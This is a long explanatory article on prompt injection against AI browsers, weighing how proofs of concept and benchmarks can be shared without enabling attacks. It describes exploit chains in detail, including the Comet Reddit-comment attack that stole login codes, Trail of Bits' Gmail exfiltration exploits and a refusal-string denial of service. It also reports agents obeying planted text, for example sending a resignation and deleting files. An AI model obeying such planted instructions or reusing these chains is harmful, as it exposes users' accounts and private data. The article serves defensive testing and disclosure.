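# Sharing proofs of concept for AI browser defences without enabling real attacks

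## AI browsers, prompt injection and why tests are shared

An AI browser, often called an agentic browser in research, is a web browser or browser extension whose AI agent reads pages and can click, type and navigate for the user. The user makes a request in ordinary language, such as to compare three hotels and book the cheapest, and the agent goes through the websites itself, usually while logged in to the user's accounts. A stranger who plants text on one of those pages can sometimes redirect the agent to a task the stranger chose. Security researchers demonstrate such flaws with proofs of concept, which range from a video to a complete working attack. The makers of AI browsers need these demonstrations to test their products, but the working part is often a few lines of plain text that anyone can copy.

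### The agent and the products

The agent runs in a loop. At each step, according to *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), software converts the current page into a form the model can read, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the software executes them in the browser. The user states the task once, at the start. The agent acts within the user's session, which is the browser state, including cookies, that each website uses to recognise a signed-in user. A mail service therefore receives the agent's clicks with the user's credentials attached.

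Several large companies now offer such an agent. Quick Online Tips' *Best AI Agents* (2026), a buyers' guide from November, lists Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Microsoft's Browse with Copilot in Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon. Google offers auto browse, a function of Gemini in Chrome. Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features* reports that Google limits it to paying subscribers in India and the US. Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026) reports that Microsoft has made agentic browsing across several sites generally available in Edge for Business.

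ChatGPT Atlas, which appears in much of the research, is no longer offered under that name. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working, and directed users to the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. The extension can send messages, fill in forms and download files in the user's own tabs, and 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI recommends it for tasks that need a signed-in Chrome session. Results measured on Atlas early in 2026 therefore describe a retired product, but OpenAI's agent still works in signed-in sessions elsewhere, and only new tests can show whether the old attacks still work against it.

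### How a summary ends in another account

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that redirects an agent from the user's task through instructions placed in content the agent reads. It is indirect because the attacker has no access to the conversation between user and agent. Instead, the attacker puts the instructions in a comment, a product review or a line of invisible text and waits for an agent to read them. The model receives the user's request and the page together as text, and cannot reliably tell which to obey. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, Brave, 2025) showed that asking Comet to summarise a page was enough to start the attack.

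One scenario in *The Agent Clicks Approve* shows that an attack can succeed even when the user makes an ordinary request. A user asks the agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps for a support team. The page's author has added a note that links to an access review on a different site and presents it as a step required before the work can continue. The agent follows the link to a consent page, where a service asks the signed-in user to give a connector access to the account. If the agent approves, it grants access that the user's request never mentioned, and it can still return and deliver a good summary.

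An ordinary browser keeps websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin is its scheme (http or https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin cannot read pages from another, so a malicious site open in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next.

This rule doesn't stop the agent from carrying data between sites, because it restrains only scripts. The agent reads pages on the user's behalf, keeps what it has read in its interaction history and can type it into the next page. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe planted text as in effect a script for the agent. They also found leaks with no attacker present. When a page contained an embedded frame from another site, and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the framed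 data into the box in every run. These leaks disappeared when the two sites were on separate pages and there was no planted text.

An attacker can exploit the same route deliberately. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious page embeds a frame from a sensitive site, such as a bank. Text planted on the malicious page gets the agent to enter a summary, including the bank details, into a form that submits itself. The attack works only if the bank's page allows other sites to embed it and its cookie settings are lax, so many real banks would not be vulnerable. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in early 2026. They carried out the theft on Atlas and found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such products is only as strong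 as the agent's resistance to injection.

### Learned defences and fixed boundaries

The strength of that resistance depends on the vendor's defences, which are of two kinds. A learned defence is a trained model or detector that resists injections with some probability, such as Chrome's injection classifier. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that the classifier checks every page the agent sees, in parallel with the model that plans the actions, and blocks actions based on content that it classes as an attempt to misdirect the agent. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, concedes that it cannot flag everything.

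A fixed boundary is a rule that ordinary code enforces whatever the model decides. Chrome keeps a list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before visiting any of them. The check is a look-up, so no wording on a web page can change its result, but it doesn't cover sites missing from the list.

In practice, defences can combine rules enforced in code with decisions made by a model. Chrome restricts the agent to a set of origins relevant to the task, and the browser can enforce that restriction in code. But when the agent proposes to visit a new origin, a model classifies it as relevant or not, so the restriction is only as reliable as the model's classifications.

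*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) argues that defences should rely mainly on code. Vardanyan reasons that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate them as a class, and that even a 1 per cent failure rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and employer. Vardanyan's company builds an agent on this principle and so has a stake in the argument, but Wang and colleagues offer some independent support. Their SOPGuard labels each piece of data with its origin, compares the label with the page the agent is about to write to, and stops for the user's approval when the two differ. On their own benchmark, it cut violations of the same-origin policy to zero and added 2 to 6 per cent to the running time. The result is impressive, but a hurried user can still approve the wrong transfer.

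### Measuring an attack

Testing a fixed boundary can be quick, because a single run in which the agent opens a listed bank site without asking proves that there is a hole. Everyone, including Chrome's engineers, already accepts that some attacks get past a classifier, so a single success there shows very little, and the important measure is how many attacks succeed.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attack goal, which is the action the planted text is meant to trigger. If the goal is to send the contents of an email to an outside address, and the agent does so in 2 of 200 cases, the rate is 1 per cent. If 10,000 people then ask their agents to summarise a page carrying similar text, and the test cases were typical of what those agents meet, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. This estimate is rough, because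 with 2 successes in 200 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the success rate depends on the attack as much as on the product. Wang and colleagues tested whether text planted on a Reddit-style page could make BrowserOS, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, leak data from an insurance site. Hand-written texts succeeded in 7 per cent of runs, while texts that an automated search had improved over repeated attempts succeeded in 53 per cent. Someone who had tried only the hand-written texts would have thought the browser fairly safe with insurance data.

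The same study shows how hard it is to compare products. Wang and colleagues had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they tested them with only hand-written texts and ran each pairing of sites 3 times instead of 100. Atlas leaked the data in about two-thirds of its 150 runs. That figure and the 53 per cent for BrowserOS don't show which browser is safer, because they come from different attacks. Comparing browsers requires running the same test on each, so whoever has the test must share it.

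### Who needs the test, and who else could use it

The vendor of the flawed product is the first to need a proof of concept, to reproduce the flaw. A description of the weakness may not be enough. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. A vendor with this requirement is in effect asking outsiders to build a working attack before it will look at the problem.

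Rival vendors also need a runnable test, since their products tend to share the design. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports flaws that the security firm considers common to AI browsers, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It does not name the affected products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor about a flaw before the public. A competitor can still check its own browser for this class of flaw, but with a runnable test it could do so in an afternoon and repeat the check after every update.

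Researchers share tests so that they can compare defences. Tests of a new defence show little if only its inventors choose the attacks. This is one reason Wang and colleagues released their code and data along with SOPGuard, which other teams can try to break.

Buyers are in the weakest position to check claims about these defences. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) tells companies that might adopt Chrome's agent that a separate model called the User Alignment Critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". The model may offer some benefit because, according to Parker, it sees only metadata about a proposed action and never the raw page, so planted text cannot reach it directly. But neither Berschadski nor Parker says how often it catches attacks. Buyers can more easily check Microsoft's promise that Copilot hands control back to the user at logins and payments, provided their security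 staff have pages designed to trick the agent into keeping control.

All of these people want a test that works. A text too weak to influence any agent is safe to publish, but it would have passed BrowserOS at 7 per cent. A text that exposes the weakness is also useful to thieves, who can use it without compiling or understanding it. Supporters of open release argue that attackers can write their own injections, and that secrecy mostly hampers the many defenders who never hear of the flaw. Supporters of withholding reply that many people who could not devise an attack can paste one. Both arguments depend partly on facts about how well a copied text works after a product has changed and what criminals have done with the texts already published.

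Much of the argument is confused because "safe" can mean three different things. One meaning is that running the test cannot hurt a user, an account or somebody's website. Wang and colleagues addressed this risk by generating imitation pages filled with invented personal data, so that nothing the agents leaked reached a real service. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts and no real user's sensitive data.

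Even if a test harmed nobody, publishing its materials may not be safe, because they can include text that works word for word against the live product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner released their test websites with placeholders instead of the real domain names, so anyone who wants to run them has to supply two domains and host the pages there. This keeps a casual visitor from setting off the test but would not delay a determined attacker for long.

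The remaining question is whether people are still exposed when the material is published. All seven vendors in the Roesner and Kohlbrenner study had more than 60 days' notice, which gave them time to fix the problem but didn't guarantee that they would. Anthropic, whose Chrome extension met the preconditions for the attack, had not replied when the two researchers published.

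## The parts of a proof of concept and which of them can be made harmless

A complete proof of concept for an AI browser has six parts: the page that carries the injection text, the user request that makes the agent read the page, the injection text itself, the attack goal, the destination for stolen data, and the code that runs and scores the test. A researcher can replace most of these with harmless substitutes before sharing it, although each substitute reduces what the test measures. The injection text is the exception, because the test measures nothing if the text no longer persuades the model.

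### The Comet demonstration, part by part

The demonstration that Chaikin and Sahib published in August 2025 had every part except the scoring code, which a single run doesn't need. The page was a Reddit post with a comment whose injection text sat behind a spoiler tag, which hides words until a reader clicks on them. The user request was one click on Comet's button for summarising the page. Following the injection text, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then used the address to request a one-time password from Perplexity, at a variant of the web address that browsers treat as a separate site, so that the existing login did not interfere. It opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the password. Finally, it posted the email address and password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over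 the account.

Putting such a comment on the real Reddit endangers anyone whose agent summarises the thread. A tester can host an imitation of the page privately, but then the test no longer shows whether Reddit would accept the comment, or whether Reddit's spoiler tag hides the words from people while leaving them readable to the agent. In *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) mapped thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that many of them depended mainly on how the injection was delivered, such as in a comment hidden in the page's code, rather than on its wording. An imitation has to copy that formatting to be a fair test, but copying it also reveals the trick. Wang and colleagues compromised by adding a small set of saved copies of real pages to their imitation ones.

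The user request is harmless, so researchers can publish it unchanged. Testers should not change it either, because the result can depend on it. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), GPT-5 ignored a text disguised as an administrator's policy while searching reviews for discount codes, but followed the instructions in a role-play text during a different task. Both the text and the task differed between these cases, so they only suggest that resistance depends on how well the text fits the task.

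The attack goal is the easiest part to replace. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, counts an attack as successful if the model reveals a canary (a made-up secret that the tester has planted), writes an agreed word or chooses a forbidden action. The Comet text could likewise have asked for a made-up code from a dummy account. However, a test with a harmless goal may overstate how often a real theft would succeed, because a model or a separate filter may refuse to handle a password but let a made-up code through. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the provider's safety classifiers blocked some responses from two Claude models during ordinary tasks with no attack, when an attached document contained login details or a phishing message. The harmless task is also shorter, and an agent that writes one word on request might still fail to complete a chain of four steps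 across three services.

In the demonstration, the stolen data was posted as a reply in a public Reddit thread. The choice of destination was part of the attack, because the user already had Reddit open and a defence that blocks only unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the reply. A tester would instead send invented data to a private server, where nobody else could read it. But if that server is unfamiliar, the test could make the same defence look effective.

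The code that runs and scores a test can help someone improve an attack, though it seems the safest part to share because it contains none. Wang and colleagues' automated search, which far outperformed their hand-written texts, used one model to write variants of the injection text and another to score them, then repeated the process from the best variants. Code that automatically resets the browser and scores each run provides the scoring step of such a search.

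### A harmless goal leaves the template intact

None of these substitutions changes the words that made Comet follow the injected instructions. If an injection ends with a request for a harmless word, anyone can replace that request with another.

In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by how the attacker constructs the text. They separate the payload, which states the attacker's request, from the construction, which is what the rest of the text does to make the model comply, such as falsely claiming to come from the user or imitating the format of a system message. To compare constructions, they gathered more than 440,000 openly licensed attack instructions. Where the text allowed it, they cut out the payload and kept the rest as a template with an empty slot.

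People who build tests already reuse the same parts in different combinations. Agent Security Bench, one of the sources for PIAtlas, contributed 2,000 templates that repeat the same 400 tool names inside a few different wrappers. An attacker with one good template and a list of goals can combine them in the same way.

The new goal may not fit the old wording, though. A plausible reason to write a code word on a page may not be a plausible reason to open somebody's email, so an attacker who copies a template may still have to revise it. PIAtlas doesn't show how often a swap works, because it records how a text is built, not whether it fools a given model.

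The value of that draft depends on how hard the original was to write. Of the 4,663 templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from published benchmarks, 38 per cent used only one of their six classes of construction, almost always some form of direct instruction. Withholding those would achieve little, since anyone could write them. Templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences, were more elaborate: 76 per cent imitated trusted formatting, against 35 per cent in the benchmarks, and 69 per cent disguised their wording, against 5 per cent. Still, only about 2 per cent of the distinct entries in that contest and one other succeeded. People usually find a text that works only after many failures, and a researcher who publishes it, even with a harmless goal, spares the next attacker most of those failures.

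### EICAR and the alert box

Older branches of security have harmless tests that anyone may publish. The best known is the 68-byte EICAR test file, which antivirus makers have chosen to treat as if it were malware. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, the file's developers wanted people to be able to test how antivirus programs respond without using a real virus. AMTSO's web page *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* starts downloading the file as soon as a browser opens the page. If the file arrives, the visitor's protection is wrongly configured or falls short of industry practice.

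A blocked download of the EICAR test file proves much less than people tend to assume, because a scanner could recognise that file and miss every real virus. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), from AMTSO, the antivirus industry's standards body for testing, describes the file as a way to check that security software is installed and active. Webroot, an antivirus vendor, compares it to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't show how good the detector is.

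Website testers use a different convention to demonstrate cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker insert a script into someone else's page, where it can read the page's data. The tester inserts a script that only opens an alert box. This is stronger evidence than a blocked EICAR file because the box appears only if the site has the flaw. Browsers also run scripts regardless of their purpose, so a site that lets the alert script through would generally let through one that steals data.

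A harmless goal for an AI browser resembles the alert box used to demonstrate a flaw in a website, because an agent that writes the agreed word has obeyed the planted text. It is less certain that the agent would also obey an instruction to steal, since the model reads the goal and may refuse a more harmful one. Anyone can replace either the harmless goal or the alert with something that steals. The alert box is still reasonably safe to publish because the site's owner can repair the flaw, after which neither the alert nor a harmful replacement works. A vendor can retrain a learned defence against a published injection text, but has no equivalent repair that rules out the next variant.

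An equivalent of the EICAR file for AI browsers would be an agreed string that every vendor's injection classifier flags. Security staff could put it in an embedded frame, a PDF or a comment behind a spoiler tag and see whether the classifier inspects those places, whether a flag stops the agent, and whether the company's logs record the flag. This would help buyers of Chrome's agent, who now have only Parker's word that the classifier checks every page the agent sees. The test would not measure how many real injections the classifier catches, and a vendor could pass it with a line of code that looks for the exact string.

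### A test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a response from Claude partway through, and applications have to handle this. In 2025, *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, included a string that made Claude's interface return a refusal. Developers could use the string to trigger the cut-off on demand without writing a prompt that broke the rules.

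The string contained no malicious instruction, but Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone, not only the developer, could stop Claude from responding by getting the string into material Claude was going to read, such as a support ticket or a wiki page. Many applications send the whole conversation back to the model at each turn, so a single copy in the history caused a refusal every time until somebody removed it. Frichette treats this as a risk in applications that feed untrusted text to the model, not as a flaw in Claude itself.

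People planted the string on web pages. The blogger Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, added it to every page of his site because he was tired of spam written by language models, and he found that Claude paused the chat when asked about those pages. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, reports that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and that each scheduled session ended when the agent fetched the page. The post compares the string to EICAR. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer stopped it, and by November the string was gone from Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

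The EICAR file has some protection against this kind of misuse. Abrams (1999) reported that most scanners ignore the string if any other characters come before it, so an article that quotes it doesn't normally set off an alarm. He also knew of one scanner that reacted to the first 30 characters regardless of what came before them. Claude's string had no such position rule, although Aphyr found that on a web page it worked only inside a code tag. Vendors could make a test string for AI browsers work only at designated test addresses, or only after the user has switched on a test mode. Restricting it to test addresses would prevent anyone from planting a working string on Wikipedia, but it would also prevent security staff from using the string to check whether the classifier reads Wikipedia comments. A test mode avoids that problem and seems the better choice.

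### Testing with the model already hijacked

Tests of a fixed boundary, such as a ban on opening local files, don't need injection text, because the ban should hold whatever the model outputs. A tester can assume that an attacker already controls the model and send the forbidden action directly to the code that would carry it out.

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) calls this method assume-compromise evaluation and applies it to a system that checks an agent's actions on a computer, such as deleting a file or running a command. The test program bypassed the model and submitted 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones. With default settings, the system blocked 277 of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 legitimate ones. Fokou had first tried the ordinary approach, with three language models in the loop, but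 the models refused every harmful action whether or not the checks were running, so those runs could not show whether the checks worked.

Fokou wrote both the system and the tests, and added rules after early runs had exposed gaps, so the score of 277 out of 280 is a poor guide to how the system would handle actions that nobody thought of. The system is also only partly a fixed boundary, since its policy rules decided just 43 cases. Most of the others went to a layer that combines pattern rules with a trained classifier, or to a second language model. A defence of that kind may block an action but miss a slight variant of it.

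Zverev and colleagues apply the same assumption to browsers. Their defence, SPIDES, relies on labels that website operators attach to parts of a page. On a shop's page, for example, the product's price is trusted, a customer's review is untrusted and the user's saved card is confidential. SPIDES hides the review and the card from the model. The model can request the review, but after that SPIDES requires the user's approval for any action that might use their accounts.

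To test SPIDES against other defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever a model read content from the attacker, the test let the attacker choose the model's output, including what it would click and type. The test therefore didn't need planted text that could persuade a model. SPIDES stopped every attack with all five models tested. SOPGuard, which had scored zero violations on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, let through between 53 and 73 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model. Both that benchmark and SOPGuard cover only leaks between sites, so SOPGuard doesn't stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site.

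SPIDES's perfect score follows from its design as long as the labels are right, as they were in MicroNet. On a site the user has listed as trustworthy, SPIDES treats anything without a label as trusted and public, so an operator who forgets to label the reviews makes the site vulnerable again. The test also assumed an ideal user who can always tell a safe approval request from an unsafe one. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and people who see that many requests may well stop reading them.

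Even a correct refusal can mislead the tester about which defence worked. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines agents that run inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In some of its configurations, the surrounding software checks an action before it reaches the sandbox, so a refusal attributed to the sandbox may have come from the earlier check. If an attacker later bypasses that check, the action will reach a sandbox that has not been tested against it. Testers need to log which layer refused the action or switch the earlier layers off.

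Outsiders seldom have that choice with a commercial AI browser, because they can't access the code behind the model. They can sometimes request the forbidden action as the user, for instance by asking the agent to open a local file, which also requires no injection text. If the file opens, the boundary has failed, but if it doesn't, the model may have refused before the boundary was tested.

A test that assumes a hijacked model also does not measure how often a web page would hijack it. The three models in Fokou's first trial refused every harmful action, while a much smaller one, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files. Assume-compromise evaluation would give an agent the same score whichever of the four models it used.

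## How red teams test AI browsers without harming users

A red team attacks a system to test it. To measure how often a web page hijacks an AI browser, the team has to run working injection text against the real model. To do this safely, it usually fakes the agent's surroundings. Any project the agent deletes is a copy, and any password it gives away is invented and goes to a server the tester owns. The attack can therefore keep a harmful goal, so the team can test whether the model would refuse a real theft.

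### A contained test, step by step

The tester begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and knows. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates attackers who own a website, and can change anything on it, from attackers who can only post there. This matters because an attacker with too much power may not need the agent at all. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who controls a shop's checkout form and can collect card numbers without hijacking the agent. In that benchmark, the attacker can post on Reddit or open an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, but can't change the layout or anything written by others.

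In one case, a user asks the agent to upvote a Reddit post. The attacker wants to take over the user's account by getting the agent to change its email address. The planted post claims that the upvote button has moved and links to the user's account settings, with further instructions in the web address.

The tester now needs a copy of Reddit that nobody else uses. Evtimov and colleagues ran open-source forum software on rented servers and filled it with pages scraped from the real site. Votes and settings work on this copy because a database supports them. On a static snapshot of the page, the agent could have clicked the link but not changed the address.

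For most of the agents, the test software first signed in to a test account on the copied site, so the agent started in a logged-in session, as it would in a user's browser. The private data in the account should be fictional but believable. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) invent a person first and then write emails and other records to match, so an agent that reads the inbox finds consistent details about that person's life.

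If the attack sends data away, the tester must own the server that receives it, and can then use the server's log to confirm what arrived. The tester must also control the new email address in the Reddit case, since working forum software may send a confirmation message to whatever address the agent types.

Before the first run, the tester writes down what will count as a successful attack, which in this example is changing the account's email address to the attacker's. After the run, a program checks the site's final state for that change. Some tests instead ask a language model to judge the record of the run, but Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn in *RedTeamCUA* that an injection can mislead this model as well as the agent. The program should also check whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that does nothing would pass the security check. In one of Evtimov and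 colleagues' set-ups, GPT-4o-mini never completed an attack, but it also completed only 30 per cent of users' tasks.

Finally, the tester restores everything to its starting state. Without a reset, the email address changed in the first run would make the attack look successful in the second run even if the agent had ignored it. Chen and colleagues' services can return to any saved state, so a tester can also replay a failure from just before it happened.

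Red teams can test a detector without running an agent. Liu and colleagues ran text detectors on 991 stored pieces of malicious text from published attacks, and on 2,707 harmless ones to check for false alarms. They tested other detectors on screenshots. Some detectors did moderately or very well when the text contained an explicit instruction, but they largely failed when it didn't. Such a test is safe because there is no agent to click on anything, but it doesn't show what an agent would have done with the text that the detector missed.

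### A benchmark built from invented pages

The same-origin policy benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026 follows this plan with pages that are almost all synthetic. In each attack run, the agent does one task on a page with private information, such as an insurance account, and then another on a different site's page, which contains planted instructions to write down what it saw earlier. GPT-5.4 generated ten kinds of private page for the first task, from banking to pharmacy, and imitations of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms for the second, making 50 pairings. Wang and colleagues placed the instructions where the user's task would lead the agent, such as inside a comment the user wanted to reply to.

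A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote down exactly the data the attacker had asked for. An agent that leaked all but one digit of a policy number would have passed. The published rates therefore understate how often agents leaked private data, though the leaks they include are hard to dispute.

Leak rates varied widely by destination. With hand-written injection texts, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked data to Google Forms in 81 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the kind of data, but to Reddit in only 3 to 42 per cent. This may be because the attacker owned the form but could only post on Reddit. The request may also have seemed more natural in a form, where people expect to enter personal details. The benchmark doesn't separate these explanations. In much smaller tests run by hand, Comet and Atlas both leaked each kind of data to Google Forms in at least two of three runs.

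The software around the model mattered too. When both ran GPT-5.4-mini, an older research agent called SeeAct leaked in more than 80 per cent of runs in 32 of the 50 pairings, while BrowserOS did so in 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have better safeguards, and note that BrowserOS's standing instructions warn the model about injections. A red team that tests only the model could therefore misjudge the browser.

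### Three larger test environments

WASP, RedTeamCUA and the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap) all use working copies of real services. They differ in how much of the user's computer they reproduce and in how they count a success.

| Environment | Realism | Containment | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues | GitLab and Reddit; the attacker can only post | Privately hosted copies of both sites | Rules check the final state; a model judges whether the attack diverted the agent |
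| RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues | A full desktop plus forum, chat and file-sharing sites; the attacker can only add text | A virtual machine and private copies of the sites | Scripts check the outcome; a model judges attempts; one success in three runs is enough |
| DTap, by Chen and colleagues | More than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, with invented users | Every service runs in its own isolated software container | Programs check the final state of the services |

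In WASP's 2025 tests, agents started on the attacker's task in 16 to 86 per cent of cases but finished it in at most 17 per cent. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence", because the hijacked agents often got lost or clicked the wrong thing. Those figures are now out of date and were a poor guide to later models, which can finish more of what they start.

RedTeamCUA tests attacks that begin on a web page and end on the user's computer, such as forum advice on installing a program that gets the agent to delete system files. The tests run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, so the damage stays there. Liao and colleagues took 50 tasks that had worked especially well against earlier agents and ran them on newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attack in 38 of the 46 runs they counted, more than any older agent, partly because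 it rarely got lost while navigating. Opus 4.6 carried out 25 of 50 and recognised the injected instructions in the other 25. Newer models have since replaced both, and the rates are higher than they would be for randomly selected tasks.

Where a test run starts can change its result as much as the model does. Liao and colleagues could start the agent on the page containing the injection or make it find that page first. On the same 50 tasks, OpenAI's former agent Operator, set to proceed without human checks, carried out 94 per cent of the attacks when it started on the page and 42 per cent when it had to find the page first. The lower figure is closer to the danger users faced at the time, but the higher one was the better warning because an agent that improves at navigation will reach more of the pages that can hijack it.

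The testers also had to decide what the imaginary user does when the agent asks for approval. Attacks on Operator succeeded in 7.6 per cent of the full benchmark's 864 cases if every relevant warning or request for approval stopped the attack, and in 30.9 per cent if the user approved everything. The rate for real users is presumably between these two figures, but the tests didn't measure it.

DTap is by far the largest of the three. Seventeen red-teaming specialists spent about 16,000 hours on it. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to hijack a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues then ran the successful attacks unchanged on eight combinations of agent software and model, so every combination faced the same test. In the browser category, attacks through planted content succeeded in 4.5 per cent of cases against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and in 62.2 per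 cent against Google's agent kit with Gemini 3 Pro.

The attacker practised on an OpenAI model, so other models might have resisted only because nobody had adapted the attack to them. This can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much harder to hijack in the browser category than Gemini. Still, the 4.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an attacker who practised on Claude would succeed. DTap's agents also reach the copied services mainly through programming tools, whereas an AI browser reads and clicks on the page itself. Chen and colleagues write that browser agents such as Atlas could be connected, but they tested no commercial AI browser.

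### The audit of Comet

Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to attack it. Trail of Bits did the work in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026. The auditors first divided the system into the user's computer, which held cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions. They then listed the tools that carry data between the two, including those that fetch web addresses, control the browser and search the browsing history. An attacker who could steer any of these tools might use it to take private data out of a signed-in account.

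All the resulting exploits had one goal. When a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, the assistant was to send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The auditors found four techniques that helped:

- instructions on how to summarise the page, which the agent tended to follow because the user had asked for a summary
- fake security measures, such as a test to keep out bots
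- text formatted to look like system instructions, which normally come from the product's developer
- text formatted to look like a message from the user

They built five exploits from these techniques. In the first, a page claimed to have an abuse-prevention system and told the agent to copy the text of a second page for verification. The second page redirected to Gmail, so the agent copied the user's emails and submitted them. The second exploit split the article into three fragments that the agent had to fetch and combine, and the first fragment redirected to Gmail. The third used the same setup but added a threatening system message. The fourth required the agent to submit content to a validator, which kept the emails and returned a reassuring verdict. In the fifth, one page impersonated the user and authorised the agent to share personal information with the attacker's site, and another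 page used that permission to ask for the emails.

The first four relied on an innocent-looking address that redirected to the user's mailbox. A fixed rule against such redirects during a summary would probably have blocked all four, whatever their wording. The fifth openly sent the agent to Gmail, so blocking it would have required a broader rule.

The threatening message in the third exploit contained several spelling mistakes, which the auditors had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the agent identified the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the mistakes to work. It doesn't explain why or say how many runs it did, and agents can respond differently to the same page on different runs, so chance may have played a part. Even so, a red team should keep the exact text of every attack, because tidying it for a report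 could stop the test from working. It should also try small variations before it declares a flaw fixed.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But in August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration got Comet to open the user's Gmail again, so an attacker could still reach Gmail through Comet despite any fixes Perplexity had made.

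### What vendors test in private

Vendors can test far more attacks than a hired auditor, and with better information. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack its own browser agent by rewarding the model for successful attacks. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator works out how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, several times. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacking model learns more from each failure than a criminal could.

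In one simulated inbox, this attacker planted an email that hijacked the agent while it was drafting an out-of-office reply. The agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind and released it to all Atlas users. But it published no success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The account dates from December 2025, and OpenAI has since retired the product.

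Anthropic publishes more numbers. For Claude Opus 4.5, an internal attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and could adapt to what it saw. Anthropic reported that 8.0 per cent of its attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 per cent with the new safeguards in place. Those figures are old, but the gap still matters to outsiders because a researcher who pays for direct access to the model tests something closer to the model alone, without the safeguards that users of the Chrome extension have.

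For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported some of its largest safety gains in resistance to prompt injection, including in browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, citing the system card, the test report Anthropic publishes with a model. This is a very good result, but less conclusive than the headline suggests. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and even if they were a random sample of what users' agents encounter, a true attack success rate of nearly 3 per cent could plausibly produce no successes in 129.

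A separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan allows some comparison between companies, although it covers prompt injection in general, not only browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, especially because an attacker can easily plant different texts on many pages.

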